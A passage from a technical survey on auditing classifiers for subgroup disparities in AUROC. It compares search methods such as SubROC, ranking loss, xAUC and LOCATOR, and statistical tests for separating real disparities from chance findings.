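AUROC can also be undefined when researchers estimate its uncertainty. They commonly use the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the subgroup's members, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the metric varies. Some of these samples contain only one class, which leaves AUROC undefined. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) drew 1,000 samples per subgroup and skipped those with a single class. The toolkit *meval* (2025) instead draws positives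 and negatives separately when data are scarce, which makes undefined values rare.

Neither solution can make up for having too few people. Suppose that only one of 50 patients is positive, and that this patient has the highest score. About 36% of the bootstrap samples leave the patient out. In the others the AUROC is exactly 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1 and suggests no uncertainty, even though it depends on a single positive patient. Drawing the classes separately gives the same interval.

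With a few more positives AUROC is defined but noisy. If the scores have nothing to do with the outcome and there are no ties, the standard deviation of the AUROC for $P$ positives and $N$ negatives is

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+N+1}{12\,P\,N}}$$

For 100 people, half of them positive, the AUROC of useless scores has a standard deviation of 0.058, close to the 0.05 for an acceptance rate of 50% in the same group. With only five positives among the 100, it is 0.133, so useless scores could easily have an AUROC from 0.25 to 0.75. Adding negatives barely reduces the standard deviation, which is still 0.129 with five positives among 10,000 people. A minimum subgroup size is therefore not enough for an AUROC audit unless each class also has a minimum.

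Guarantees that hold for many comparisons at once need far more data. In a simulation with three groups, Movahhedrad and colleagues tried to confirm a true AUROC difference of 0.04 between two scores. Their method succeeded in none of 500 attempts with 2,000 people per group, in 32 with 8,000, and in all 500 with 32,000. Their intervals are conservative by design because they cover every mix of the groups and assume very little about the scores, but a subgroup defined by four or five attributes rarely has even 2,000 members.

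*KAISEN* (2026), an audit framework for clinical risk models, reports each group's AUROC only as a description and bases its formal test on error rates. It flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and stresses that too little data is not evidence that no disparity exists.

Sources disagree somewhat about whether AUROC depends on the share of positives. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* lists it among the measures that don't depend on prevalence, while Siegl and colleagues call it sensitive to class balance. If every negative case in a dataset had ten identical copies, the AUROC would stay the same, so in that sense it doesn't depend on prevalence. But it matters more to an auditor that the estimate gets noisier as the smaller class shrinks, so a search through thousands of subgroups will tend to rank the most unbalanced ones at the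 top.

### Groups with similar risks

A subgroup can also have a low AUROC even when the model estimates every member's risk correctly. AUROC measures how well scores separate positives from negatives, which is harder when the members all have similar risks.

A model can give every patient their true risk and still have a much lower AUROC in one subgroup than in another. For example, half of the patients in one subgroup might have a 10% risk and half a 90% risk, while in another subgroup of the same size, half have a 40% risk and half a 60% risk. The AUROC is 0.90 in the first subgroup, 0.60 in the second and 0.825 for the two combined, so an audit would find the second subgroup 22.5 points below the combined figure. Because the predictions are already right, improving the model could not close that gap without new information about the patients.

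Variety also explains much of the 0.81 in the earlier example, where group A is 90% positive and group B is 10% positive. A score that gave everyone in A 0.9 and everyone in B 0.1 would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each group, because it wouldn't distinguish between members of the same group, but 0.90 in the union.

AUROC can fall as conditions are added to a subgroup, even when the model treats everyone equally well. Each condition that predicts the outcome, such as an age band in a model of heart disease, removes some of the differences in risk that made ranking easy in the whole population. A search for the lowest AUROC may therefore just find the patients whose risks are most similar. Bias Scan would find only chance differences in the example with true risks, because outcomes match the predictions in both subgroups.

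## Ways to search for subgroups with low AUROC

An auditor can search for subgroups with low AUROC even though AUROC is not a sum over people. The auditor can calculate AUROC for one candidate subgroup after another, skipping those that provably don't need checking. The auditor can also search over pairs of people, or replace AUROC with a similar measure that is a sum over people.

### A ranking score from astronomy

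*Understanding Where Your Classifier Does (Not) Work* (Duivesteijn and Thaele, 2014) looked for subgroups on which a classifier performs poorly, using a classifier for images from a telescope on La Palma. Gamma rays and protons both cause flashes of light when they hit the atmosphere, and the classifier predicts which one caused each flash.

Their score gives each positive case a penalty equal to the number of negatives that the classifier ranks above it, counting ties as half. The average penalty is the group's ranking loss, and a subgroup's score is its ranking loss minus that of the whole dataset. In their example of five positives and four negatives, one positive ranks below three negatives, another ranks below one, and the other three rank above all the negatives, so the ranking loss is (3 + 1)/5 = 0.8.

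Ranking loss and AUROC are closely related. In a group with $P$ positives and $N$ negatives, the penalties add up to the number of pairs in the wrong order, which is $(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,PN$. Dividing by $P$ gives

$$\text{ranking loss}=N\,(1-\mathrm{AUROC})$$

The factor $N$ strongly favours groups with many negatives. A group with 1,000 negatives and a good AUROC of 0.9 has a ranking loss of 100, while a group with 50 negatives can't have a loss above 50, even if every pair is in the wrong order.

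Siegl and colleagues, who designed SubROC, ran this score on the Adult income data. The top-scoring group was married people, with a ranking loss of 588 compared with 477 for everyone. The classifier did rank married people less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.83 overall. But no group with fewer than 478 negatives could have had a positive score, however badly the classifier ranked its members.

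Duivesteijn and Thaele limited their own searches to one condition per subgroup to keep the results easy to interpret. Their method also works with more conditions, which an intersectional audit would need.

### SubROC's scores and weights

SubROC scores a subgroup by subtracting the subgroup's AUROC from the overall AUROC. It can also use the same difference for the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against the true positive rate as the threshold changes. That area depends heavily on how many of the subgroup's members are positive.

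Searching by AUROC gap alone returns tiny groups. With a minimum size of 20, the top result on the Adult data was a group of exactly 20 people, aged 30 to 33, with a vocational degree and not living in a family. The classifier scored the group's one negative above all 19 positives, so the AUROC was 0.

Siegl and colleagues therefore multiply the gap by two weights. The first is the size weight described earlier, the number of members raised to the power $\alpha$. The second is the size of the smaller class divided by the size of the larger one, raised to the power $\beta$. With both powers at 1, the group of 20 scores 0.83 × 20 × 1/19 = 0.87, while married people score about 334. SubROC can also subtract the highest score of any broader group, so that a narrower group ranks high only if it scores well above all the broader ones.

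With all these adjustments, the five top results on the Adult data were:

| Subgroup | People | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 5,280 | 0.75 |
| Husbands | 4,638 | 0.76 |
| Working at least 55 hours a week | 1,210 | 0.75 |
| Wives | 554 | 0.73 |
| Capital gains below $114 | 10,331 | 0.81 |

A single condition defines each of these groups, although "husband" and "wife" combine sex with marital status. Putting full weight on size therefore makes the search close to checking one attribute at a time. An auditor looking for intersections probably needs a smaller $\alpha$.

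### A planted subgroup

To test whether SubROC finds a known weakness, Siegl and colleagues planted one in a classifier's predictions for the Adult data. They randomly picked a subgroup of 54 people defined by at most three conditions and multiplied its members' scores by −1, which reversed their order. The subgroup's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.10.

The unweighted AUROC search didn't include the subgroup in its top ten, probably because many groups of 20 or 30 people had an even lower AUROC by chance. With the weights and the adjustment for broader groups, the search put two close matches at the top of the list at all three weight settings.

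Ranking loss and the precision-recall score both failed. None of their top ten groups had an overlap with the planted one above 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match. For ranking loss, the formula shows why. The subgroup had about 11 negatives, so its ranking loss was only 9.9, far below the 477 for everyone. The precision-recall area was still 0.62 after the reversal, because about 43 of the 54 people were positive. (The paper's explanation refers to more negatives than positives, but its figures imply the opposite.)

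The test used only one planted subgroup and the most extreme kind of error. It shows that the weights can matter a great deal, but not how often SubROC would find a milder problem.

### One pair in the wrong order

SubROC checks conjunctions exhaustively and uses optimistic estimates to skip some of them. For the unweighted gap, it needs the lowest AUROC that any narrower group could have. There are three cases:

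- If every positive in the group ranks above every negative, the same is true in every narrower group, so the AUROC stays at 1.
- If the only flaws are ties, a narrower group could contain nothing but tied people, so the lowest possible value is ½.
- If at least one negative ranks above a positive, a narrower group could consist of just those two people, so the lowest possible value is 0.

Almost all real groups fall in the third case. If a group has 10,000 pairs and one is in the wrong order, its AUROC is 0.9999, but the bound still allows a narrower group within it to have an AUROC of 0, so the search must examine those narrower groups. Siegl and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, meaning that some set of members reaches it, but the bound is weak because that set can be as small as two people.

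The weights have a more useful bound. When $\beta$ is at least as large as $\alpha$, a group's combined weight is highest if it keeps everyone in the smaller class and equally many people from the larger one. The weight of any narrower group is therefore at most

$$\bigl(2\min\{P,N\}\bigr)^{\alpha}$$

With both powers at 1 and an overall AUROC of 0.83, a group with 100 negatives and many more positives can't contain a subgroup that scores above 200 × 0.83 = 166. If the auditor wants only the worst subgroup, the search can skip this group once it has found married people, who score 334.

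### When skipping saves time

Siegl and colleagues timed searches with up to four conditions, with and without the bounds. The table gives the speed-up for AUROC on the four largest datasets, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to the same value. A figure below 1 means the bounds made the search slower.

| Dataset | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 101.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
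| Adult | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Bank | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Credit | 83.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

The 101-fold speed-up cut the Census search with up to four conditions from about 20 hours to 12 minutes, probably because the search soon found tiny groups with an AUROC of 0, which are the results an auditor should trust least. No group can have a lower AUROC, so an unweighted search can stop once it has found enough groups at 0. This search evaluated only 1% of the candidates. With up to three conditions, the search had to evaluate 83% and took 80 minutes, even though there were fewer candidates.

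A small weight removes this shortcut because a larger group could outscore the tiny ones, so the search takes about as long as it would without bounds. At weight 1, the searches were 2 to 8 times faster, mostly because of the bound on the weights. The Census search took 3.2 hours instead of 21, and the Adult search took 2 minutes instead of 16. On the three smallest datasets, the bounds slowed the AUROC search at every setting, but those searches took less than half a minute anyway.

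The bounds sped up the search more for the other two scores. Speed-ups on the same four datasets ranged from 7.6 to 539 times for ranking loss. For the precision-recall score, they reached 22.6 times at weight 1.

### Requiring enough people in each class

The AUROC bound is much stronger if the auditor considers only subgroups with at least $k$ positives and $k$ negatives. Siegl and colleagues don't give a bound for this case, but one follows from the definition of AUROC. No eligible subgroup of a group can have a lower AUROC than the one computed from the group's $k$ lowest-scored positives and $k$ highest-scored negatives.

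A narrower group's AUROC is the average AUROC of all its subsets with $k$ positives and $k$ negatives, since every positive-negative pair appears in equally many of these subsets. At least one subset therefore has an AUROC no higher than the narrower group's. Replacing that subset's positives with the $k$ lowest-scored positives in the original group, and its negatives with the $k$ highest-scored negatives, can't increase the AUROC, so the result is a lower bound on the narrower group's AUROC. SubROC's bound is the case $k = 1$.

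Suppose a group has 100 positives, with 10 scored at 0.3 and 90 at 0.8, and 100 negatives, with 10 scored at 0.6 and 90 at 0.2. Only the 10 low positives score below the 10 high negatives, so 100 of the 10,000 positive-negative pairs are in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0.99.

| Minimum in each class | Lowest possible AUROC of a narrower group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.96 |

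If the search has already found a subgroup with an AUROC of 0.70, requiring at least 20 members in each class lets it skip every subgroup within this group. Computing the bound only requires sorting the members' scores. An AUROC audit needs a minimum in each class anyway, because AUROC estimates are noisy in small groups.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, argue more generally for setting a minimum group size instead of weighting scores by size, because multiplying an unreliable estimate by the group's size also multiplies the noise. In their simulation, one group with 8% of the population was truly unusual, and another with 15% was not. With 30 people sampled from the smaller group, the size-weighted score ranked the wrong group first more than 20% of the time.

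Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the distribution of outcomes in a group with that in the population. The argument about noise applies equally to AUROC, but their method for finding the best group doesn't. The method requires that when a group's parts have different distributions, at least one part has a higher divergence than the whole. The equivalent doesn't hold for AUROC, because a group can have a lower AUROC than any of its parts.

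### Searching over pairs

For conjunctions, an auditor can turn AUROC back into a sum by treating each positive-negative pair as one record. A pair meets the condition "female" if both people are female. A pair of a black woman and a white woman meets "female" but neither "black" nor "white". Two people both belong to a subgroup exactly when their pair meets every condition that defines it, so the conjunction that selects the people in a subgroup also selects the pairs within it.

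Let $A$ be the overall AUROC, and let $\phi_{ij}$ again be 1 for a pair in the right order, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. If a subgroup $S$ has $P_S$ positives and $N_S$ negatives, its gap weighted by its share of all pairs is

$$\frac{P_SN_S}{PN}\,\bigl(A-\mathrm{AUROC}(S)\bigr)=\frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i,j\in S}(A-\phi_{ij})$$

This has the same form as the weighted gap in error rates, with pairs instead of people, so pattern mining needs no new theory. Only pairs in the wrong order, and ties when $A$ is above ½, can raise the sum. The score of any narrower group is therefore at most

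$$\frac{P_SN_S}{PN}\,A\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{AUROC}(S)\bigr)$$

Suppose the overall AUROC is 0.8 and a subgroup containing a tenth of each class has an AUROC of 0.6. The subgroup contains 1% of the positive-negative pairs, so its weighted gap is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. No narrower group within it can have a weighted gap above 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.0032.

The approach does not work for the other kinds of subgroup. A list such as "aged 18–24 or 25–34" also includes pairs with one person from each age band, which brings back the quadratic problem that rules out the subset scan. For a halfspace, both people have to pass the threshold separately, which cannot be checked with a single weighted sum for the pair.

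The main difficulty is the number of pairs. Five thousand people in each class make 25 million pairs, which is large but feasible, since SliceLine has searched 192 million records on a cluster. A search that evaluates subgroups one at a time doesn't have to list the pairs, because it can compute both the score and the bound by sorting each subgroup's members. An integer program would be harder to run, because it needs a membership variable for every record. The 25 million pairs also come from only 10,000 people, so a tool's built-in significance test would greatly overstate the evidence.

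Weighting by pairs favours large groups even more than the ordinary weighted gap does. If a group has the same mix of classes as the population, its share of the pairs is the square of its share of the people. In the earlier comparison, the larger subgroup (30% of the population, a gap of 5 points) had three times the weighted gap of the smaller one (1%, 50 points). Weighted by pairs, the larger subgroup scores 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.0045 and the smaller one scores 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, a ratio of 90.

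To reduce this tilt, the auditor can set a minimum size and replace $A$ in the sum with a lower target. The lower target works like the penalty per member for ordinary gaps. If the overall AUROC is 0.8, the two subgroups have AUROCs of 0.30 and 0.75. With a target of 0.5, the small subgroup has a positive score and the large one a negative score.

### Comparing a group's positives with all negatives

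A simpler way to get a sum is to change who is compared with whom. For each positive person $i$, calculate the share of all $N$ negatives in the population whom that person outranks:

$$h_i=\frac1N\sum_{j\ \text{negative}}\phi_{ij}$$

The average of $h_i$ over all positives is the overall AUROC. The average over a subgroup's positives is the probability that a random positive from the subgroup outranks a random negative from the whole population. Each $h_i$ is the same for every subgroup the auditor considers, so a search can treat it like a decision in an audit of false negative rates. In the regression auditor, for example, the cost of including a person is $(h_i-A)/n$ for a positive and zero for a negative, where $n$ is the number of people. The auditor can run a second search over negatives, using the share of all positives who outrank each one.

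*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) introduced these measures as "balanced xAUC" and used them to compare known groups, not to search for new ones. The paper also compares one group's positives directly with another group's negatives. Borkan and colleagues (2019) proposed similar measures for classifiers that detect toxic comments, but they leave the subgroup out of the background it is compared with. Each person's value then depends on the subgroup, so the score is no longer exactly a sum, although the difference is small when the subgroup is small.

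In one experiment, Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the COMPAS data to rank defendants who did not reoffend above those who reoffended violently. The results depended on the comparison:

| Comparison | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC within the group | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Group's non-reoffenders against all reoffenders | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Group's non-reoffenders against the other group's reoffenders | 0.60 | 0.81 |

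An AUROC audit would identify white defendants as the group ranked less accurately. But white defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely to rank as safer than black reoffenders than black defendants who did not reoffend were to rank as safer than white reoffenders. In heart-disease data, Kallus and Zhou found an AUROC of 0.77 for both women and men. But men who became ill outranked healthy women 80% of the time, while women who became ill outranked healthy men 74% of the time.

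Like false positive rates, these comparisons depend on base rates. The average for a group's negatives equals one minus the group's average false positive rate when the threshold is set at each positive person's score in turn. The calibrated tool described earlier gave every defendant a risk of 70% or 30%, and group 2 had more high-risk people. If reoffenders count as positive, a random reoffender outranks a random non-reoffender from group 1 with probability 0.76 and a random non-reoffender from group 2 with probability 0.59, although the tool's risk estimates are accurate for both groups.

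### Credit for each person

*Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* divides the overall AUROC among individuals. Each pair in the right order earns each member half a point, and a person's normalised credit is their average over all their pairs. For someone in the positive class, this is half of $h_i$. A decision tree then predicts the credits from people's attributes, and its leaves are the reported groups. In the Adult data, married people had an average credit of 0.41, compared with 0.45 for everyone.

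Averaging positives and negatives together can hide a problem. In the earlier union example, everyone in group A outranks everyone in group B. Group A's nine positives rank just below its only negative, and group B's only positive ranks just below its nine negatives. The table doubles the credits to put them on the same scale as AUROC.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC within the group | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
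| Group's positives against all negatives | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Group's negatives against all positives | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Average credit, doubled | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A search over positives reports only group B, and a search over negatives reports only group A. The decision tree does not distinguish between the two groups, because A's well-ranked positives offset its badly ranked negative, and the reverse happens in B. An auditor who uses comparisons with the whole population should therefore search positives and negatives separately, and calculate the ordinary AUROC of each subgroup found.

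The same paper also fits decision trees to pairs of one positive and one negative person, sampling roughly 10,000 people to keep the number of pairs manageable. The tree can split on either person's attributes, so it finds combinations of two groups that the model ranks poorly against each other. An income model ranked married high earners above unmarried low earners with small capital gains 99% of the time, but it ranked one group of high earners, defined by education and capital gains, above married low earners only 43% of the time.

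Counting pairs in the wrong order can also show where improvement would raise the overall AUROC most. In data from the lender Lending Club, the model had an AUROC of 0.56 among grade C loans, which contained 9% of all pairs. Another combination of grades had an AUROC near 0 but contained only 1% of the pairs, so the grade C loans had four times as many pairs in the wrong order.

### Searching by loss first

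*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presents AFISP, a method that searches for subgroups using the model's loss and calculates each one's AUROC only at the end. AFISP first finds the part of the data where the model's expected loss, given the patients' characteristics, is highest. A rule-learning program then describes the groups in that part with up to three conditions.

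AFISP was tested on a model that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics. The model's overall AUROC was 0.986. Within the worst-performing tenth of the data, AFISP found 13 subgroups with an AUROC significantly below a chosen threshold of 0.944. The lowest AUROC was 0.81, for 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 subgroups involved more than one characteristic, so checking characteristics one at a time would have missed them.

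The researchers compared AFISP with Slice Finder, which checked 34,716 possible groups and reported 748, including all 13. This is reassuring about AFISP's search, but Slice Finder also looks for high loss, so the comparison can't show how many groups have a low AUROC and an ordinary loss. Groups A and B in the union example are like this, since their Brier scores are the same as the union's.

### A local AUROC for each person

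*Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues, October 2026) introduced LOCATOR. This method calculates a separate AUROC for each person, weighting each positive-negative pair by how similar its two members are to that person. It then trains a second model to predict these local AUROCs from people's characteristics and splits the population at the median prediction.

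Ren and colleagues say that this avoids the loss of statistical power from dividing data into subgroups. That seems too strong, because each local AUROC still depends mostly on a small neighbourhood. A person's weight is $(1-d)^{15}$, where $d$ is the average difference between two people on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight is 0.21 at a distance of 0.1 but only 0.035 at 0.2, and a pair's weight is the product of two such numbers.

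The paper applies LOCATOR to PREVENT, a model used under US guidelines to decide who should receive treatment for cholesterol and blood pressure. In test data from a US health survey, PREVENT had an AUROC of 0.88 in the better half. The paper gives both 0.78 and 0.73 for the worse half, but its 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.77 contains only 0.73. The same split also showed a gap among 355,122 people in the UK Biobank, though a smaller one, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.71. Older age, being male, smoking and taking blood pressure medication were all associated with a lower local AUROC.

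LOCATOR is better suited to showing where a model ranks people poorly than to finding the worst subgroup. A complex model, rather than a short rule, defines its two halves, and a small intersectional subgroup could easily go unnoticed within one of them.

Ren and colleagues' most useful idea for other searches is a check on whether a low AUROC comes from errors in the model's predicted risks. In one simulation, they evaluated the model that had generated the data, and LOCATOR still found halves with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.88. They therefore compare a group's observed AUROC with the AUROC it would have if the predicted risks were right. For the earlier subgroup of patients with risks of 40% and 60%, the expected AUROC is 0.60. If the observed value is also about 0.60, refitting the model with the same information won't help. If it is well below 0.60, the model ranks these patients less accurately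 than its predicted risks imply.

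## Telling a real disparity from a chance one

A search for the worst subgroup will find one that looks badly treated even when the classifier is fair. Suppose 10,240 people have ten yes/no attributes, with ten people for each of the 1,024 combinations, and a classifier accepts or rejects each person by tossing a fair coin. The chance that it rejects all ten people with a given combination is 1 in 1,024. An auditor should therefore expect about one combination with an acceptance rate of 0% and about one with 100%.

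Testing each subgroup separately still produces many false alarms. Ten yes/no attributes give 59,049 conjunctions, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag up to about 2,950 of them by chance.

Chance affects the weighted gap less because the metric discounts small groups. In a population of 10,240, a subgroup of ten people who were all rejected has a weighted gap of only 0.0005. The largest chance values come from bigger groups, such as the 180 subgroups defined by two attributes. Each contains a quarter of the population, and its weighted gap has a standard deviation of 0.002. The worst subgroup of any size will typically have a weighted gap of about 0.006. With a tenth as many people, chance gaps are about three times as large, and this fair classifier would usually exceed a limit of 0.01.

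### Scanning data without bias

Kearns and colleagues object that Bias Scan, the subset scan of Zhang and Neill, tries to audit all possible subgroups, which creates "a severe multiple-hypothesis testing problem" and risks overfitting, or finding patterns that exist only in one dataset. Their own method uses classes of rules with limited complexity, for which they can guarantee that findings carry over to new data.

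However, Bias Scan's subgroups have limited complexity too. The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of people for whom a class of rules can pick out every possible subset. A class needs at least $2^v$ rules to have a VC dimension of $v$. Four attributes with five values each give 923,521 subgroups, which is less than $2^{20}$, so their VC dimension is at most 19. Halfspaces over 18 attributes, which Kearns and colleagues used in their experiments, also have a VC dimension of 19.

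The multiple-testing problem is real, but Zhang and Neill correct for it by comparing their highest score with the highest scores in data without bias:

1. Scan the real data and record the highest score.
2. Keep everyone's attributes and predicted probability, but draw new outcomes at random from those probabilities, so that the predictions are right by construction.
3. Scan the simulated data in the same way and record its highest score.
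4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose highest score is at least as high as the real one.

Statisticians call this a parametric bootstrap. Every simulated dataset goes through the same search as the real one, so the comparison accounts for the number of subgroups and their overlap.

If an auditor had chosen the 202 women charged with misdemeanours in the COMPAS data in advance, an ordinary test would give a p-value below 0.000001. Correcting for the search over subgroups raises it to 0.035.

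A low p-value is evidence that the predictions are wrong somewhere, but the measured gap may still be larger than the true one, as Zhang and Neill found on held-out data.

### Shuffling the protected class

Boxer and colleagues use a permutation test for Conditional Bias Scan, which compares members of a protected class with similar people outside it. They make many copies of the dataset, randomly reassign who belongs to the class in each copy, and repeat the whole scan on each one. A subgroup is significant at the 5% level if its score is higher than the top score in 95% of the shuffled copies.

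The permutation test is slow: if one scan takes 90 seconds, scanning 1,000 shuffled copies takes 25 hours. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, would be much faster. But for a million subgroups it would require a p-value below one in 20 million, and Boxer and colleagues say it would dramatically reduce the scan's ability to detect bias.

Shuffling also gives members and outsiders about the same mix of attributes, so a regression fitted to the outsiders fits the members too. The scan relies on this regression to compare members with outsiders who have the same attributes. In the real data, the members may be younger or have more prior offences, and the regression has to make predictions for people unlike those it was fitted to. Its errors can then raise the real score without raising the shuffled ones, and an auditor can mistake a poor fit for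 a significant bias. Shuffling membership only among people with similar estimated probabilities of belonging to the class can reduce this problem.

Boxer and colleagues warn that permutation tests can be too conservative, and that poor estimates in the shuffled copies can make the scan miss a real bias.

Each protected class also needs its own test. An auditor who applies four kinds of scan to ten classes runs 40 tests, and should expect about two false alarms at the 5% level even if the classifier is fair.

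### Guarantees from limited complexity

An auditor can also calculate in advance how far the measured gaps could be from the true ones. Kearns and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for weighted gaps. For a fixed classifier, a sample of $m$ people and a class of subgroups with VC dimension $v$, the error is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{v\log m+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The bound holds for every subgroup in the class at once, so it doesn't matter how the auditor searched. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many people. But the theorem leaves out constant factors, so an auditor can't use it to calculate a margin of error.

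It is also of little use for the plain gap, whose error is the weighted gap's error divided by the subgroup's share of the population. If weighted gaps are accurate to within 0.005, the plain gap for a subgroup with 1% of the population is accurate only to within 50 percentage points. This is why Kearns and colleagues consider it statistically necessary to ignore very small groups.

Němeček and colleagues give a bound with explicit constants for Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD), the largest difference between a subgroup's share of the accepted people and its share of the rejected people. With $d$ yes/no attributes and $N$ people in the smaller of the two samples, the true MSD exceeds the measured one by at most

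$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The proof takes a standard bound for a single subgroup, extends it to all $3^d$ subgroups, and adds the errors of the two samples. The same argument limits how far the true value can fall below the measured one.

For ten attributes and $\delta = 0.05$, which gives 90% confidence, a measured disparity of 0.05 has these ranges:

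| People in each sample | Error term | Possible true disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0 to 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.006 to 0.094 |

With 10,000 people in each sample, the bound can't distinguish a disparity of 0.05 from zero. Ruling out zero takes at least about 76,000 people in each sample, and even 100,000 only just rules it out. A lender who accepts 10% of applicants would need data on about 760,000 applicants to reach that minimum.

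The bound is looser than necessary. It uses 2 for each attribute where the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, would be enough, and it includes a factor of 2 that the standard inequality for averages doesn't require. Without these excesses, the error terms fall to 0.054 and 0.017, and about 12,000 people in each sample are enough.

Even the tighter bound is calculated from the worst case for every subgroup and doesn't account for overlap between them. If the coin-tossing classifier had accepted 10,000 people and rejected 10,000, chance alone would typically produce an MSD of about 0.02. A permutation test would therefore clearly distinguish a disparity of 0.05 from chance, although the bound can't.

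### Testing on held-out data

SubROC, which searches for subgroups with unusual AUROCs, tests its findings on data not used in the search. Siegl and colleagues split each dataset into four equal parts, for training the classifier, searching, testing and final evaluation. They test only the 100 highest-scoring subgroups, however many the search examines.

For each subgroup being tested, SubROC draws 1,000 random groups from the test data, each with the same number of people and the same balance of positives and negatives as the subgroup. The p-value is the share of random groups whose AUROC is at least as low as the subgroup's. Matching size and balance matters because AUROC is noisier in small or unbalanced groups. SubROC then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported subgroups to 5%, however much the subgroups overlap.

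Siegl and colleagues compared a plain search by AUROC gap with their full method, which also weights subgroups by size and class balance:

| Dataset | Average size, plain search | Significant in top five, plain search | Average size, full method | Candidates that passed, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 25 | 1 | 6,753 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult | 27 | 0 | 6,492 | 77 of 100 |
| Credit | 24 | 0 | 1,506 | 38 of 100 |
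| Bank | 22 | 0 | 311 | 22 of 100 |
| Approval | 29 | 0 | none found | 0 of 41 |

On the Adult data, the plain search returned groups of about 27 people with an average gap of 92 points, and none of the top five was significant. These groups had only about one negative member each, like the group of 20 described earlier. The full method returned groups of about 6,500 people with an average gap of 6 points, and all five were significant.

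That perfect result is partly by design, because the full method removes subgroups that fail the test before it picks its top five. The 77 of 100 candidates that passed are better evidence. The groups also contain, on average, more than half of the 12,210 people in the search data. The result therefore doesn't show that SubROC can confirm a problem in a small intersection.

Splitting the data works poorly when the dataset is small. With fewer than 2,500 people in the search part, the test rejected almost every subgroup.

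SubROC's p-values can also be slightly too low. If none of the 1,000 random groups does as badly as the subgroup, SubROC records a p-value of 0, which is lower than 1,000 draws can support. A common remedy adds one to both the number of groups that do as badly and the total number of groups, which gives 1/1,001. For a single subgroup out of 100 to pass the correction, its p-value must be below 0.0001, so the auditor would need more than 10,000 random groups. This hardly matters for the Adult data, where many subgroups pass together and the threshold is therefore much looser.

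### Groups too small to test

Some groups are so small that no test could show a disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates this limit. If a classifier rejects half of the population, a group of ten is at a significant disadvantage only if at least nine of its members are rejected. If it rejects 90% of the population, a group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected, to show a significant disadvantage. The chance of rejecting all of 35 randomly chosen people is then $0.9^{35}$, or about 2.5%, which is the cut-off on each side of a two-sided 5% test.

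These limits apply to a single test. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 subgroups, the minimum of 35 rises to 101.

Ferrara and colleagues use a normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian test for small ones. The Bayesian test starts by treating all acceptance rates as equally plausible, updates them with the observed counts, and checks whether the middle 95% of plausible gaps between rates includes zero. This avoids the normal approximation where it fails, but small groups still provide limited evidence. The procedure tests one subgroup at a time, so an auditor who runs it on thousands still has to correct for the number of tests.

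Many auditors leave small groups out or merge them into an "other" category, which can remove many of the subgroups an intersectional audit is meant to examine. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give an example with 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only six were Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by sex, four age bands and four racial categories made 32 groups, of which eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. A minimum size of 1%, or 50 patients, would exclude all of these small groups.

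### Borrowing from similar groups

Herlihy and colleagues instead estimate results for small groups using data from related ones. They calculate a metric for every group, then fit a regression to these figures with terms for each attribute value and each full combination. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can therefore draw on other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. The regression can also use medical information, such as the average number of earlier hospital visits.

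The regression gives less weight to groups with noisy figures, and a lasso penalty shrinks terms that the data don't clearly support. Every group keeps its own figure if there is no penalty, while a very strong penalty gives all groups the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose a penalty between these extremes by cross-validation.

Empirical Bayes, a simpler method used for comparison, moves each group's figure towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group is small. Suppose the average acceptance rate is 50% and groups' true rates typically differ from it by about 10 points. If a classifier rejects everyone in a group of six, the estimated acceptance rate is 40%, because six rejections are weak evidence. If it rejects everyone in a group of 600, the estimate is 2%.

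Herlihy and colleagues tested their method, structured regression, on a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from 73,988 admissions and compared each sample's estimates with the values in the full data. Across six metrics, including AUROC, structured regression was substantially more accurate than using each group's own sample figure, especially for groups of 25 or fewer.

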